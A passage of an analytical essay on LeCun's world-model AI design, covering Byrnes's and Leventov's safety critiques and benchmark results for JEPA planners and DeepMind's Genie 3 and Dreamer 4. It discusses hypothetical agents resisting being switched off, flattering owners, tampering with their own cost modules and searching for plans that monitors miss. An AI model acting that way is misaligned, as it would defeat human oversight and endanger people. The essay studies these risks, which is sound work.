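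This is instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require a desire to dominate. LeCun's point about intelligence and domination could be correct without refuting the argument.

One could respond by removing the three drives, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be essential for such a system to work at all. LeCun's account partly supports him. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun described curiosity as taking an action because its outcome is uncertain and then correcting the world model. He thinks future AI systems should be able to do this. Byrnes adds that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, cause the same problem.

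Another reply is that treating the machines well should be enough, since people feel hunger, pain and curiosity too and still make good colleagues. But people also have drives toward kindness and friendship. Byrnes points out that sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, and that being nice to them doesn't make them nice in return. They may cooperate only while it benefits them.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can predict. For example, a robot that models only its own arm cannot discover that flattering its owner would keep its battery charged. The problem becomes serious once the world model covers people and institutions and the critic has learned which situations serve the agent's objectives in the long run.

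### A learned score for kindness

The obvious solution is to put kindness into the intrinsic cost as well. LeCun's suggestions for this are only a few phrases long, so Byrnes had to guess at an implementation, and he admits that LeCun may have meant something else.

In his version, developers record video from a robot's camera and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether humans nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Each frame's score is a weighted average of these ratings, with pain counting against it. The developers train a network to predict this score for any frame, freeze the network, and place it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes calls the network the Prosociality Score Model.

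Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips until they deliriously thank it again and again. The first four ratings could all be 10, with no sign of pain. Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is pretty likely, though he doesn't claim that the robot would certainly do this. A person can know that heroin feels wonderful and still not seek it out, and the agent's plans likewise depend on what its critic has learned to predict.

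The underlying difficulty is that both the score and the critic have to generalize, which means performing well in situations that differ from their training examples. The score has to generalize from the rated frames to everything the robot will ever perceive, and the critic from the costs in the robot's past to the costs of plans it has never tried. Errors in the score give the agent the wrong drives, and errors in the critic make it misjudge which plans will satisfy the drives it has.

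The agent's own search makes both problems worse. Byrnes gives the example of an AI whose score happens to rise when it watches films of happy people. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain texture effects raise the score even more. The AI could become dangerous when somebody wants to turn the film off, because it would have a reason to resist.

The same thing could happen to the robot with the knife. Suppose its guardrail relies on a network that detects people but misses a person under a cloth. Throwing the tablecloth over the person and then swinging the knife straight across might score 3 for effort and 0 for the guardrail. The system would choose this plan over the long way round, which scores 4, because it prefers the lower total. A stricter rule that discarded every plan with a predicted violation wouldn't help, because the system would predict no violation.

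Searching more plans increases the danger. If the critic gives a falsely excellent score to one plan in 10,000, a planner that samples 1,000 plans at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding one. With 100,000 samples it is almost certain to find one, and it will choose that plan because it appears to be the best. This resembles model exploitation, except that the error is in how the critic scores the outcome, and the prediction can be accurate. Byrnes is especially worried about an AI that can invent new technology, since many of its options will be unlike anything in its past.

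LeCun's 2022 paper suggests a partial defense: when predictions are uncertain, the planner can minimize the uncertainty of the cost along with its expected value. That helps when the system detects its uncertainty, but not when a frozen scoring function gives a frame the top score with no sign of uncertainty. Byrnes sees some promise in a similar idea, a penalty for unfamiliar plans, but he thinks the most obvious versions would also cripple the agent's ability to learn new things and do research.

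A commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost in the paper takes latent states as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the first generalization problem but wouldn't remove it, and that latent states would be much harder for people to rate. He also asked how an immutable cost could work if the latent states keep changing as the agent learns. The question matters because a fixed cost can come to reward something different when the meaning of its inputs changes.

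Byrnes compares LeCun's paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that devotes only a few vague sentences to whether the species will care about humans. He would stop all other work on such a program until somebody had answered that question. LeCun sees safety as an ordinary engineering problem, and in a session summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* he compared the level of risk to that of airplanes. Trial and error did make flying safe, but a planner with a flawed cost function, unlike an airplane, effectively searches for actions that its inspectors forgot to test.

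### Leventov's modified design

Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes the same month in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), which refers to the design by the name of its hierarchical world model, H-JEPA. He first questions whether a conflict between selfish and social drives is a defect. He argues that people live with that conflict, and that a completely obedient robot could be dangerous in the hands of bad people. The second point is also an argument against LeCun's guardrail of submission to humans.

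Leventov's main proposal is an extra module called the Altruism Controller. For each kind of situation, it would record how much of a plan's score comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones, such as power and resources. Saving energy should usually count most when a robot plans how to open a cabinet, and the effect on people when it plans a whole day. If resources account for an unusually large share of the score of a plan for the day, or if the situation is completely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or have the configurator adjust the actor.

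He would also add modules to the critic to judge whether a plan meets human standards in fields such as ethics, psychology and science. An instruction to make people happy depends on a lot of theory about what happiness is, and he thinks humans and AI need to agree on that theory first. He concedes that humans themselves disagree about it, that the work would resemble a Manhattan Project, and that a network might be unable to learn these fields by imitation.

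Leventov addresses the problem of changing latent states in what is evidently his comment under Byrnes's post. He treats immutability as a matter of degree. Developers could slow learning in the higher levels of the world model, or allow it only between versions, so that the cost terms and people's understanding of the system could keep up. He suggests that those levels might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. That would be a severe restriction on a machine that LeCun wants to learn from experience.

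Leventov doesn't claim that any of this guarantees safety. The controller might fail or the robot might tamper with it, and a robot that can tamper with its own parts can also change the "immutable" intrinsic cost. He agrees with Byrnes that LeCun's confidence on this point is unjustified, but he says other practical approaches, including training on human feedback, are not provably safe either.

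A commenter answered that he didn't have even a vague idea what code would implement the proposal. Leventov responded with another post, proposing to train the world-model agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model, so that the agent would learn its values from the kind of system it was supposed to replace.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do before there is a solution. Byrnes wants strong reason to expect a good result before anyone completes the rest of the design. Leventov thinks the design could work, but only after an enormous amount of new science, which people would need AI's help to produce. For now he would study it mainly as practice in finding flaws in AI-written safety proposals. He would develop it seriously only if language models stalled, as LeCun predicts they will.

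They also differ on how much additional monitoring helps. Every module Leventov adds is another learned evaluator with its own errors. If the agent keeps planning until the Altruism Controller raises no alarm, its search will tend to select plans whose problems the controller misses. The controller would be more useful if an alarm stopped the robot and called a person.

### Whether a separate goal component helps

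Byrnes sees some value in the modular design. In the comments under his post, he wrote that it matters that one data structure is labeled as the world model and another as the critic, even if each consists of a trillion unreadable numbers. Researchers then know where each one is, what it does and how it changes, so they can intervene in more ways. If they could read a trained critic well enough, they could directly compare what it scores favorably with what they intended, without relying on a perfect intrinsic cost. This gives LeCun's design an advantage over a language model, which has no component labeled "goals". Leventov's controller depends on the same advantage, because it can compare social and instrumental motives only if the design scores them separately.

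One commenter doubted that the modules would match their labels, because the actor and the critic may each develop their own predictive knowledge and planning abilities, and the actor may end up maximizing something other than the critic's score. Byrnes considered this a secondary concern. He worries most about a failure in which every module does what its label says and the system still plans to kill people.

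LeCun's design also has a Mode 1, in which the policy bypasses the guardrails by acting without consulting the cost module. A policy trained on safe plans will usually reproduce safe movements, but it may not in an unfamiliar situation, and nothing checks the movements before the robot acts. Its safety then depends on how well training generalizes, and LeCun criticizes language models for the same dependence. Engineers could require a check before every action, but this would slow the robot down.

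A separate goal component may not be readable, and even a readable one can be wrong. Cost A for the cart was a single line that anyone could understand, but the cart was still rolling when it reached the worker. LeCun's approach is sound for simple physical limits, such as a maximum arm speed near people. Engineers can write, read and test the rule, and the planner will apply it in situations that nobody anticipated, if perception works.

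Nobody can write empathy or submission to humans as a formula, so developers would probably have to train a model to score plans on them using human judgments, much as they now train language models on human ratings. The contrast between safety by design and safety by fine-tuning is therefore weakest for the two guardrails that LeCun considers most important. His planner would use the learned score at every decision, which could catch bad plans that training never covered, but each search would also be a new chance to find a bad plan that scores well.

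The separate component therefore makes an agent easier to inspect and correct, but it doesn't make a powerful agent safe by construction, as LeCun claims it does. Byrnes hasn't shown that such an agent would turn against people either, because his argument rests on thought experiments about his own reconstruction of a few phrases. Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from either argument. They could train a scoring function for some social goal, freeze it, have a strong planner search at length for plans that score well, and then ask people whether they approve of the highest-scoring plans.

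## The joint-embedding planners built so far

The planners that LeCun and his collaborators have published since his 2022 paper contain about three of the modules it describes: perception, a world model and an actor that searches for actions. They have no drives, guardrails or critic. Each planner instead scores a predicted outcome by its distance from a picture of the desired one. Four of these systems, published between June 2025 and October 2026, are the best test so far of premise 3, which requires a world model that stays accurate across many domains and over long horizons.

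### How training works

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest recipe. The system of the same name learns from recordings of camera images and the accompanying actions, which contain no rewards or task descriptions.

The recipe has two networks. An encoder turns the image at time *t* into a latent state *z*ₜ, a list of 192 numbers. A predictor takes *z*ₜ and the action *a*ₜ and returns a guess, *ẑ*ₜ₊₁, at the next latent state. The encoder then processes the next image in the recording, which gives the actual latent state *z*ₜ₊₁, and training adjusts both networks to reduce

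prediction loss = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖²,

the squared distance between the guess and the actual latent state. Neither network has to redraw the image, so the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

This loss has a weakness because the encoder produces both the input and the target. For the cart on its rail, the encoder could output 0 for every image and the predictor could always predict 0. The loss would be zero at every step, but the model would be useless because its output would be the same wherever the cart was. Researchers call this failure collapse.

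Maes and colleagues prevent it with a regularizer, an extra term in the loss, called SIGReg. It pushes the latent states in each training batch to spread out in a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same width in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the cloud onto 1,024 random directions and compares each one-dimensional result with a bell curve. If every image maps to the same point, each projection is a spike and the penalty is large. The full loss is

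loss = prediction loss + *λ* × SIGReg,

where *λ*, usually 0.1, sets the strength of the regularizer. It is the only number in the loss that needs careful tuning. The earlier method closest to this one had six.

Collapse can happen in practice. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel without the regularizer on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. A linear readout of the latent states then recovered nothing about where the block was. With the regularizer, it explained 95 percent of the variation in the block's state.

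### How planning works

To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished result, and the encoder turns it into a latent state *z*goal. The planner looks for the actions that

minimize ‖*ẑ*ₕ − *z*goal‖²,

where *ẑ*ₕ is the predicted latent state at the planning horizon, as in Zhu's goal-reaching task. LeWorldModel searches with the cross-entropy method. The planner samples many action sequences at random, runs each through the predictor, keeps the best and samples the next batch from around them. After several rounds it carries out the first few actions and replans.

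This rule scores only the last predicted state. If the goal is a picture of a knife in a sink, the rule would not penalize a plan that brings the blade close to people on the way there, because the picture contains no information about the route. LeCun's guardrails were supposed to check every predicted state, but none of the four systems has one in its cost function. Fu and colleagues write in their ethics statement that use on physical robots requires independent safety mechanisms. LeCun argued for the design on the grounds that it would build safety into the planner, but for now safety has to come from outside it.

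### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

In June 2025, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reported the line's main result on physical robots. The team at Meta trained the system in two stages. In the first, an encoder with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The team hid patches of each clip and trained a predictor to fill in the latent states of the missing patches. Taking the target states from a slowly updated copy of the encoder prevented collapse without SIGReg.

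Internet video doesn't come with a record of actions, so this model could not yet predict the effects of a robot's movements. For the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a Franka robot arm by remote control. Each action is seven numbers that describe changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, short for "action-conditioned".

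The researchers then tested it on Franka arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot movements. The table averages the results from the two labs, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
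| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These success rates are rough, since 16 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. Oddly, the arm was also better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one. Still, the planner's advantage over Octo on most of the object tasks is too large to be chance, and the planner achieved it in unfamiliar rooms without a reward or any training on the specific tasks.

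However, people did much of the planning. For pick-and-place, the researchers gave the system three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked toward the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4. In LeCun's design, a higher level of the world model would produce such subgoals. Assran and colleagues say that pick-and-place without subgoals would require long-horizon planning, which their system can't yet do reliably.

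In a timed comparison, the planner looked only one step ahead, and the training frames were a quarter of a second apart. Choosing each action still took 16 seconds, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task needed almost five minutes of computation. The model's forecasts were accurate enough to guide the arm but not precise. In one reaching task, the correct movement was about 10 centimeters, but the planner's best-scoring movement was about 5 centimeters in the right direction. Replanning corrected for this error, and the arm ended within 4 centimeters of its goal in all three reaching tests.

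The same comparison is some evidence for predicting latent states rather than video. In an interview quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), LeCun said that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future will fail. When Assran and colleagues planned with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, it took four minutes to choose each action. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 80 percent of the time with a cup and 50 percent with a box in the same lab. But the researchers believed this was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so video models may do better with more work.

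Some of the failures came from the camera's position. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer from the image which direction a command would move the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all their experiments. A world model that depends on manual camera placement is far from accurate across many domains.

### Smaller models and longer plans

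LeWorldModel followed in March 2026. It has 15 million parameters, compared with roughly 1.3 billion for V-JEPA 2-AC, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Its best-known result is that it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a planner built on a frozen general-purpose image encoder. DINO-WM represents each image with about 200 times as many pieces as LeWorldModel does. LeWorldModel is no faster than PLDM, an earlier planner that also learns its own encoder, but it completes a full plan in less than a second.

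Maes and colleagues tested it only in simulation. It did better than both rivals on Push-T and at moving a two-joint arm to a target. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both rivals were better in Two-Room, where an agent walks from one room to another. The researchers suspect that the regularizer, SIGReg, hurt the Two-Room result, because very few numbers are needed to describe such a simple world and SIGReg pushes the model's representation to fill 192 dimensions.

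They also measured the model's prediction error when something strange happened. When an object jumped to a random place, the error rose sharply in all three environments. When an object suddenly changed color, the error rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant. The model therefore seems to track objects' positions more than their appearance, which is what a planner needs.

Maes and colleagues acknowledge that its planning horizons remain short. Zhang, Terver and colleagues tackled that limitation in *H-JEPA* in October 2026. All five authors list LeCun's company among their affiliations, and their system shares its name with the hierarchical world model in his 2022 paper.

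H-JEPA stacks several world models. The lowest is LeWorldModel, and each level above it predicts twice as far ahead per step, in its own latent space. The planner starts at the top level, where it looks for a coarse route to the goal. The first state on that route becomes a subgoal for the level below, which plans in finer steps and passes its own subgoal down. The lowest level outputs the movements. The system thus generates the kind of subgoal that people had to supply as photographs for V-JEPA 2-AC.

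The largest gain came on Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze from camera images.

| Levels | Success on Visual AntMaze |
|---|---|
| 1 (LeWorldModel) | 18% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 63% |

One reason for the gain is that the higher levels measure distance to the goal better. The robot's legs swing many times faster than its body moves through the maze, so their position is hard to predict far ahead, and the upper encoders learn to leave it out. At the lowest level, the distance to the goal is almost the same everywhere until the robot gets close, so it gives the planner little guidance. At the higher levels, the distance rises smoothly along the corridors.

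The full gain required both better distances and dividing the trip into stages. When Zhang and colleagues kept the single-level planner but measured distance in a higher level's latent space, the three-level model succeeded only 21 to 22 percent of the time. With three levels, a hierarchy that divided the trip into stages but used one shared latent space succeeded only about half as often as H-JEPA.

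On Push-T, two levels did at least as well as one, but three did badly even with the most computing power. Zhang and colleagues think the cause is a shortage of data. Each training clip has to fit inside one recording, and Push-T recordings are short, so the three-level model could use only 58 percent of the transitions available to LeWorldModel, and the four-level model only 14 percent. The hierarchy with a shared latent space failed on the same data at the same depth, which supports this explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the other tasks retained 75 to 88 percent of their transitions at three levels, which is not hugely more than 58 percent.

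When the researchers moved to videos of real robots, they found another form of collapse. The scene, lighting and objects changed from one recording to the next, but the background hardly moved within a recording. The encoder could therefore make prediction easy by encoding only the background. SIGReg doesn't prevent this because it is applied to latent states pooled over many recordings, and these can form a perfect bell curve even if each recording contributes only a single point. Planning performance fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a third term to the loss, which requires a small network to predict the action taken between two consecutive latent states. The network can't do this if the encoder leaves out the robot.

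With this addition, a second level improved the plans, but no robot carried them out. The researchers scored each plan by how closely it followed a human operator's recorded path, and they name control of a physical robot as the next step. A plan can closely follow the human's path and still miss the cup by a centimeter, so this is much weaker evidence than the trials with V-JEPA 2-AC.

### A planner that starts from a policy

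LeWAM, which Fu and colleagues also published in October 2026, trains a world model and a policy together in a network with about 17 million parameters. The policy learns from recorded actions. For each plan, it proposes several action sequences, using the world model to predict the state before each next action. The planner then adjusts every sequence to bring its predicted outcome closer to the goal and picks the best one. LeCun's 2022 design also combines a fast policy with slow planning, but its policy learns from finished plans, whereas LeWAM's policy supplies the initial action sequences.

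LeWAM plans much more efficiently than sampling at random. Across four simulated tasks, it produced 52.5 plans per second, about 32 times as many as LeWorldModel's 1.6. Over ten tasks, LeWAM succeeded 94 percent of the time and LeWorldModel 51 percent. The gap was wider on tasks with a lot of contact between objects, where LeWAM succeeded 90 percent of the time and LeWorldModel 29 percent.

Most of these tests placed the goal 25 steps away. When Fu and colleagues moved it to 100 steps on four tasks, LeWAM's success rate was 46 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older LeWorldModel. That is a big improvement, but LeWAM still failed more than half the time at a distance a person would hardly need to plan for.

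It is also unclear how much the world model contributes to the system's performance. In one set of tests on four tasks, the policy alone succeeded 87 percent of the time, without comparing any predicted outcomes. Planning added about 15 percentage points on Push-T. Training on prediction may also have improved the policy, because the policy and the world model share an encoder, but much of the system's skill plainly comes from imitating its recordings.

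The physical trials tested only the policy, not planning. Fu and colleagues ran the policy directly on a robot in three tasks, without a goal image. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 26 for π0.5, a much larger robot model. These results are respectable for a small network, but V-JEPA 2-AC remains the only one of the four systems that has planned and acted on a physical robot.

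### A proof and a stress test

LeCun's research group released two preprints within days of each other in late May 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) described one as a theorem and the other as a stress test.

The theorem is about whether the latent states correspond to the real variables of the world, which for the cart might be its position and speed. The encoder receives only images, where information about both variables is spread across thousands of pixels. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training can recover the true variables up to a rotation. LeJEPA, the training method that introduced SIGReg, combines that regularizer with an alignment term that rewards the encoder for giving similar latent states to related observations, such as consecutive frames.

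The theorem assumes that the variables follow rules that stay the same over time, that each step adds random noise, and that the variables have a Gaussian distribution. In such a world, straight-line functions of a variable stay more correlated from one moment to the next than curved ones do. If a variable's values at consecutive moments have a correlation of 0.9, the corresponding quadratic function has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, and the cubic one 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Training that rewards agreement between moments therefore favors the undistorted variable. Klindt and colleagues also proved that within this class of worlds, the guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution.

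A rotation does not harm planning, because it leaves distances unchanged. If the cart differs from its goal by 3 units of position and 4 of speed, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the two numbers to about 4.95 and 0.71, but the distance is still 5. A planner that minimizes distance will therefore choose the same actions. Klindt and colleagues proved that planning in the latent space is optimal in this case.

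The rotation makes the system harder to inspect. Neither 4.95 nor 0.71 is a speed, so an engineer who wanted to add a speed limit would first have to work out how the axes had rotated, for instance by comparing latent states with measured speeds. *DSReg* (2026) presents a training method intended to remove this obstacle by recovering each variable separately.

Klindt and colleagues also tested their result on images of a simulated two-joint arm. According to Tech Times, when the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the latent states accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the true joint angles. The figure never exceeded 50 percent when the data came from a policy whose pursuit of goals kept the arm to a narrow set of positions.

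ARYA Labs, which is developing a rival kind of world model, argues in a press release, *An A.I. Architecture Worth Billions Has a Mathematical Ceiling, New Proofs Show* (2026), that the theorem puts a permanent limit on the whole approach. The company says no amount of data or computing power can make a JEPA trustworthy over long horizons, because gravity, turbulence and markets don't behave like a gently drifting bell curve.

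This goes well beyond what Klindt and colleagues proved. Their theorem doesn't guarantee exact recovery in a world outside its conditions, but a model can be useful without being exact, and they also proved that the guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. The theorem concerns training with a Gaussian regularizer, which V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't use. A forecast of risk can't rely on it to show whether these planners will work in the open world.

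The stress test is evidently *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform that runs different world models and planners on the same tasks. Researchers can change one feature of a simulated environment at a time, such as lighting, object shape or physics, and see whether a model trained without the change still works. In an earlier version, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues used the platform to examine how well DINO-WM copes with such changes.

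According to ARYA Labs, planning success with a leading world model in the May benchmark fell from about 50 percent under normal conditions to 12 percent when the agent changed color and 6 percent when the background changed. ARYA Labs has a commercial interest in these numbers, and they describe only one model. But the drop is consistent with the trouble V-JEPA 2-AC had with camera positions and the collapse Zhang and colleagues found when backgrounds varied. At least some of these systems apparently fail after changes in color that would not stop a person from doing the same task.

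### The five questions

**What does the model predict?** All four predict how a scene in front of a camera will change when a robot or a simulated agent moves. None predicts how software, markets or institutions will respond. V-JEPA 2 comes closest to predicting what people will do. Assran and colleagues trained an additional network on its latent states to predict what somebody in a kitchen would do one second later, and the right action was among its top five predictions about 40 percent of the time. But the network does not predict how people would react to a robot, and a planner would need that prediction to manipulate anyone.

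**How far ahead do the planners predict?** V-JEPA 2-AC predicted one step ahead in its timed test. LeWAM can plan toward goals 100 simulated steps away, but it usually failed on the tasks Fu and colleagues tested. H-JEPA's upper levels predict further ahead, but its tasks still end within one short episode.

All four planners search over actions, and this is the part of their design that works best. LeWAM and H-JEPA both made the search more successful while using less compute, but a better search is also better at finding flaws in the world model. The developers already guard against this to some extent. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of their robot arm to about 13 centimeters because the training data contained few larger movements, and LeWAM's planner applies a small penalty for moving far from what the policy proposed.

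A person sets the goal for each task by supplying a picture. The systems have no hunger, curiosity or other standing drives, so Byrnes's argument about what such drives lead to doesn't yet apply to them. But the person doesn't control the goal completely, because the encoder determines which differences between two pictures count. In the maze, the same goal picture roughly specified both a location and a leg position at the lowest level, but only a location at the higher ones. Both the cost function and the world model therefore depend on what the encoder has learned.

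**What can the system act on?** It can move one robot arm on a table or an agent in a simulation.

These systems also carry nothing over from one task to the next. The world model's weights stay fixed during planning, and the cost function ignores everything after the last predicted state. A charged battery or a disabled off switch would lower the cost only if it helped the system match the goal image within the next few moments. On this evidence, instrumental convergence is not a practical concern for any of these systems.

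### What is still missing

The four systems would need several further abilities before the relocation claim could apply to them.

One is **abstract goals**, such as "keep this factory running" or "win the customer's trust", which no photograph can show. H-JEPA's higher levels are a step toward representing such goals, since they can represent a place without a posture. But this abstraction appeared only where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others. In the two tasks that involved moving objects by hand or gripper, Push-T and the cube, the speeds were too similar and the higher levels discarded very little.

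Language would be the natural way to state such goals, but both Assran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work. Assran and colleagues have already connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos well, scoring 84 percent on one standard test. A further step would be to have a language model set the planner's goals. If these planners acquire abstract goals that way, the resulting agent will be partly a language model, and it will be hard to say that the risk has moved from one line of research to the other.

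Planning in **open-ended domains** is further off. LeWAM needs a separate model for each task and each type of robot, H-JEPA's planning tests in simulation used a fixed camera and background, and V-JEPA 2-AC has worked with one kind of robot arm. More data and larger models may help, as they did for language models. Enlarging V-JEPA 2's encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters raised its score on anticipating kitchen actions from 33 to 38 percent. Nobody has yet published a comparable trend for planning success.

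The systems also don't **learn while acting**. All four learn from a fixed set of recordings. An agent that pursued goals and learned from its own experience would collect the narrow kind of data that led to poor recovery in the test with the two-joint arm. To avoid this, it would need something like the curiosity that LeCun wants to build in. But curiosity is also one of the three drives that Byrnes expects to set such an agent against the people in charge of it.

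## Google DeepMind's generated worlds and the agents trained in them

An agent that learns from its own experience needs an environment to act in. Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can break things. The joint-embedding planners avoid this problem by learning only from recordings, while Google DeepMind is working on world models that generate environments for the agent to practice in.

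Premise 4 requires somebody to join a world model to goals and the means to act, and few organizations could do that as easily as DeepMind. Three of its systems from the second half of 2025 supply the parts. Genie 3 generates worlds, and Dreamer 4 learned to play a video game inside its own predictions. SIMA 2 is a language model trained to play games, and it has also practiced in worlds from Genie 3. DeepMind also develops Gemini, the language model inside SIMA 2.

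### A world generated frame by frame

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a model that turns a written description into an environment a person can explore in real time. The network uses the description, the frames it has already generated and the user's latest input to predict the next frame the user would see, 24 times a second. Genie 3 is therefore an explicit world model, though its output is an image rather than a latent state.

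Unlike Marble, Genie 3 doesn't rely on a three-dimensional model of the scene. If a user looks away from a tree and then back, the tree is still there only because the network can refer to earlier frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that this visual memory goes back about one minute and that the worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, after which small errors have had time to build up. Users of Genie 2, the previous version, could act for only 10 to 20 seconds, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025).

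Genie 3 supports a narrow range of actions. A user can move around and type a request to change the weather or add a character, but an agent inside the world can't necessarily make such changes itself. Dreamer 4's developers could not compare their model with Genie 3 on Minecraft, because Genie 3 supports only camera movements and one generic "interact" button. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list interaction among several independent agents as an unsolved problem, so Genie 3 would be a poor place for an agent to practice manipulating others.

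A planner could in principle query Genie 3 as the cart's planner queried its model, but this would be far too slow. A model that generates video in real time would need almost 17 hours to compare 1,000 one-minute plans, unless 1,000 copies ran at once. Zhu describes a second use for a world model, supplying simulated experience from which a policy can learn. The computing then happens before the agent has to act.

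### How a policy learns inside a world model

Before Genie, Ha and Schmidhuber showed in 2018 that agents could learn entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues recount in *World Models* (2026).

In the example of the cart on its rail, the planner had to compare nine plans before moving the cart. A policy would instead choose a push, the world model would predict where the cart goes, and the cost function would score the result. Training would then make pushes that led to good scores more likely. After enough simulated runs, the policy could drive the cart without the world model, which an engineer could then delete.

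Training would also build model exploitation into the policy, because the policy would inherit the model's errors. The cart's model left out the spring bumper, so under cost B the policy would learn to push left twice and would do the same on the real rail.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applied this method to Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. The system, Dreamer 4, had to find a diamond without practicing in the real game. Finding one takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 3 had already found diamonds without human data, but it learned by playing the real game (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023).

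Dreamer 4's training has three phases. In the first, it learns the world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, which include every key press and mouse movement. One network compresses each frame into a latent state *z*. Training then mixes *z* with random noise,

noisy state = (1 − *τ*) × noise + *τ* × *z*,

where *τ* lies between 0 and 1, and a second network learns to recover *z* from the noisy state, the earlier frames and the player's actions. To predict a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. It can do this 21 times a second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

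In the second phase, imitation, the researchers labeled the recordings with 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and added two outputs to the network. One, the policy, predicts what a human player would do next on a given task. The other predicts the reward a player earns for completing the task.

Reinforcement learning comes last. From a recorded moment, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the two continue in turn without the game. The reward output scores the imagined run. A further output, the value *v*, estimates how much reward will follow from each state. In simplified form, training compares that estimate with what the run earned:

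advantage = (*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …) − *v*ₜ,

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ*, set to 0.997, makes later rewards count for less. If the advantage is positive, training makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy from the second phase.

### The Minecraft results

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games that started in random worlds with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of games in which an agent obtained each item. The middle column shows Dreamer 4 before reinforcement learning, and the last column shows an imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images.

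| Item | Dreamer 4 | Before practice in the world model | Gemma 3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 |
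| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven games out of 1,000. It found one in only about one in 40 of the games in which it made an iron pickaxe. The successful games took 20.7 minutes on average, about an experienced player's pace. Seven successes are too few to learn much from about how well the agent finds diamonds. The iron pickaxe results are better evidence that the imagined practice worked, since practice raised the share of games in which the agent made one from 16.9 to 29.0 percent.

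The larger improvement came before any imagined practice. A policy trained from scratch by imitation on the relevant part of the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 0.6 percent of games. Starting from the world model's network raised this to 16.9 percent. Learning to predict video therefore helped the policy mainly by giving it a better representation of the game. That representation also worked better than Gemma 3's, although Gemma 3 was trained with far more data and computing power. LeCun could reasonably cite this result in favor of learning from video, but it comes from one game.

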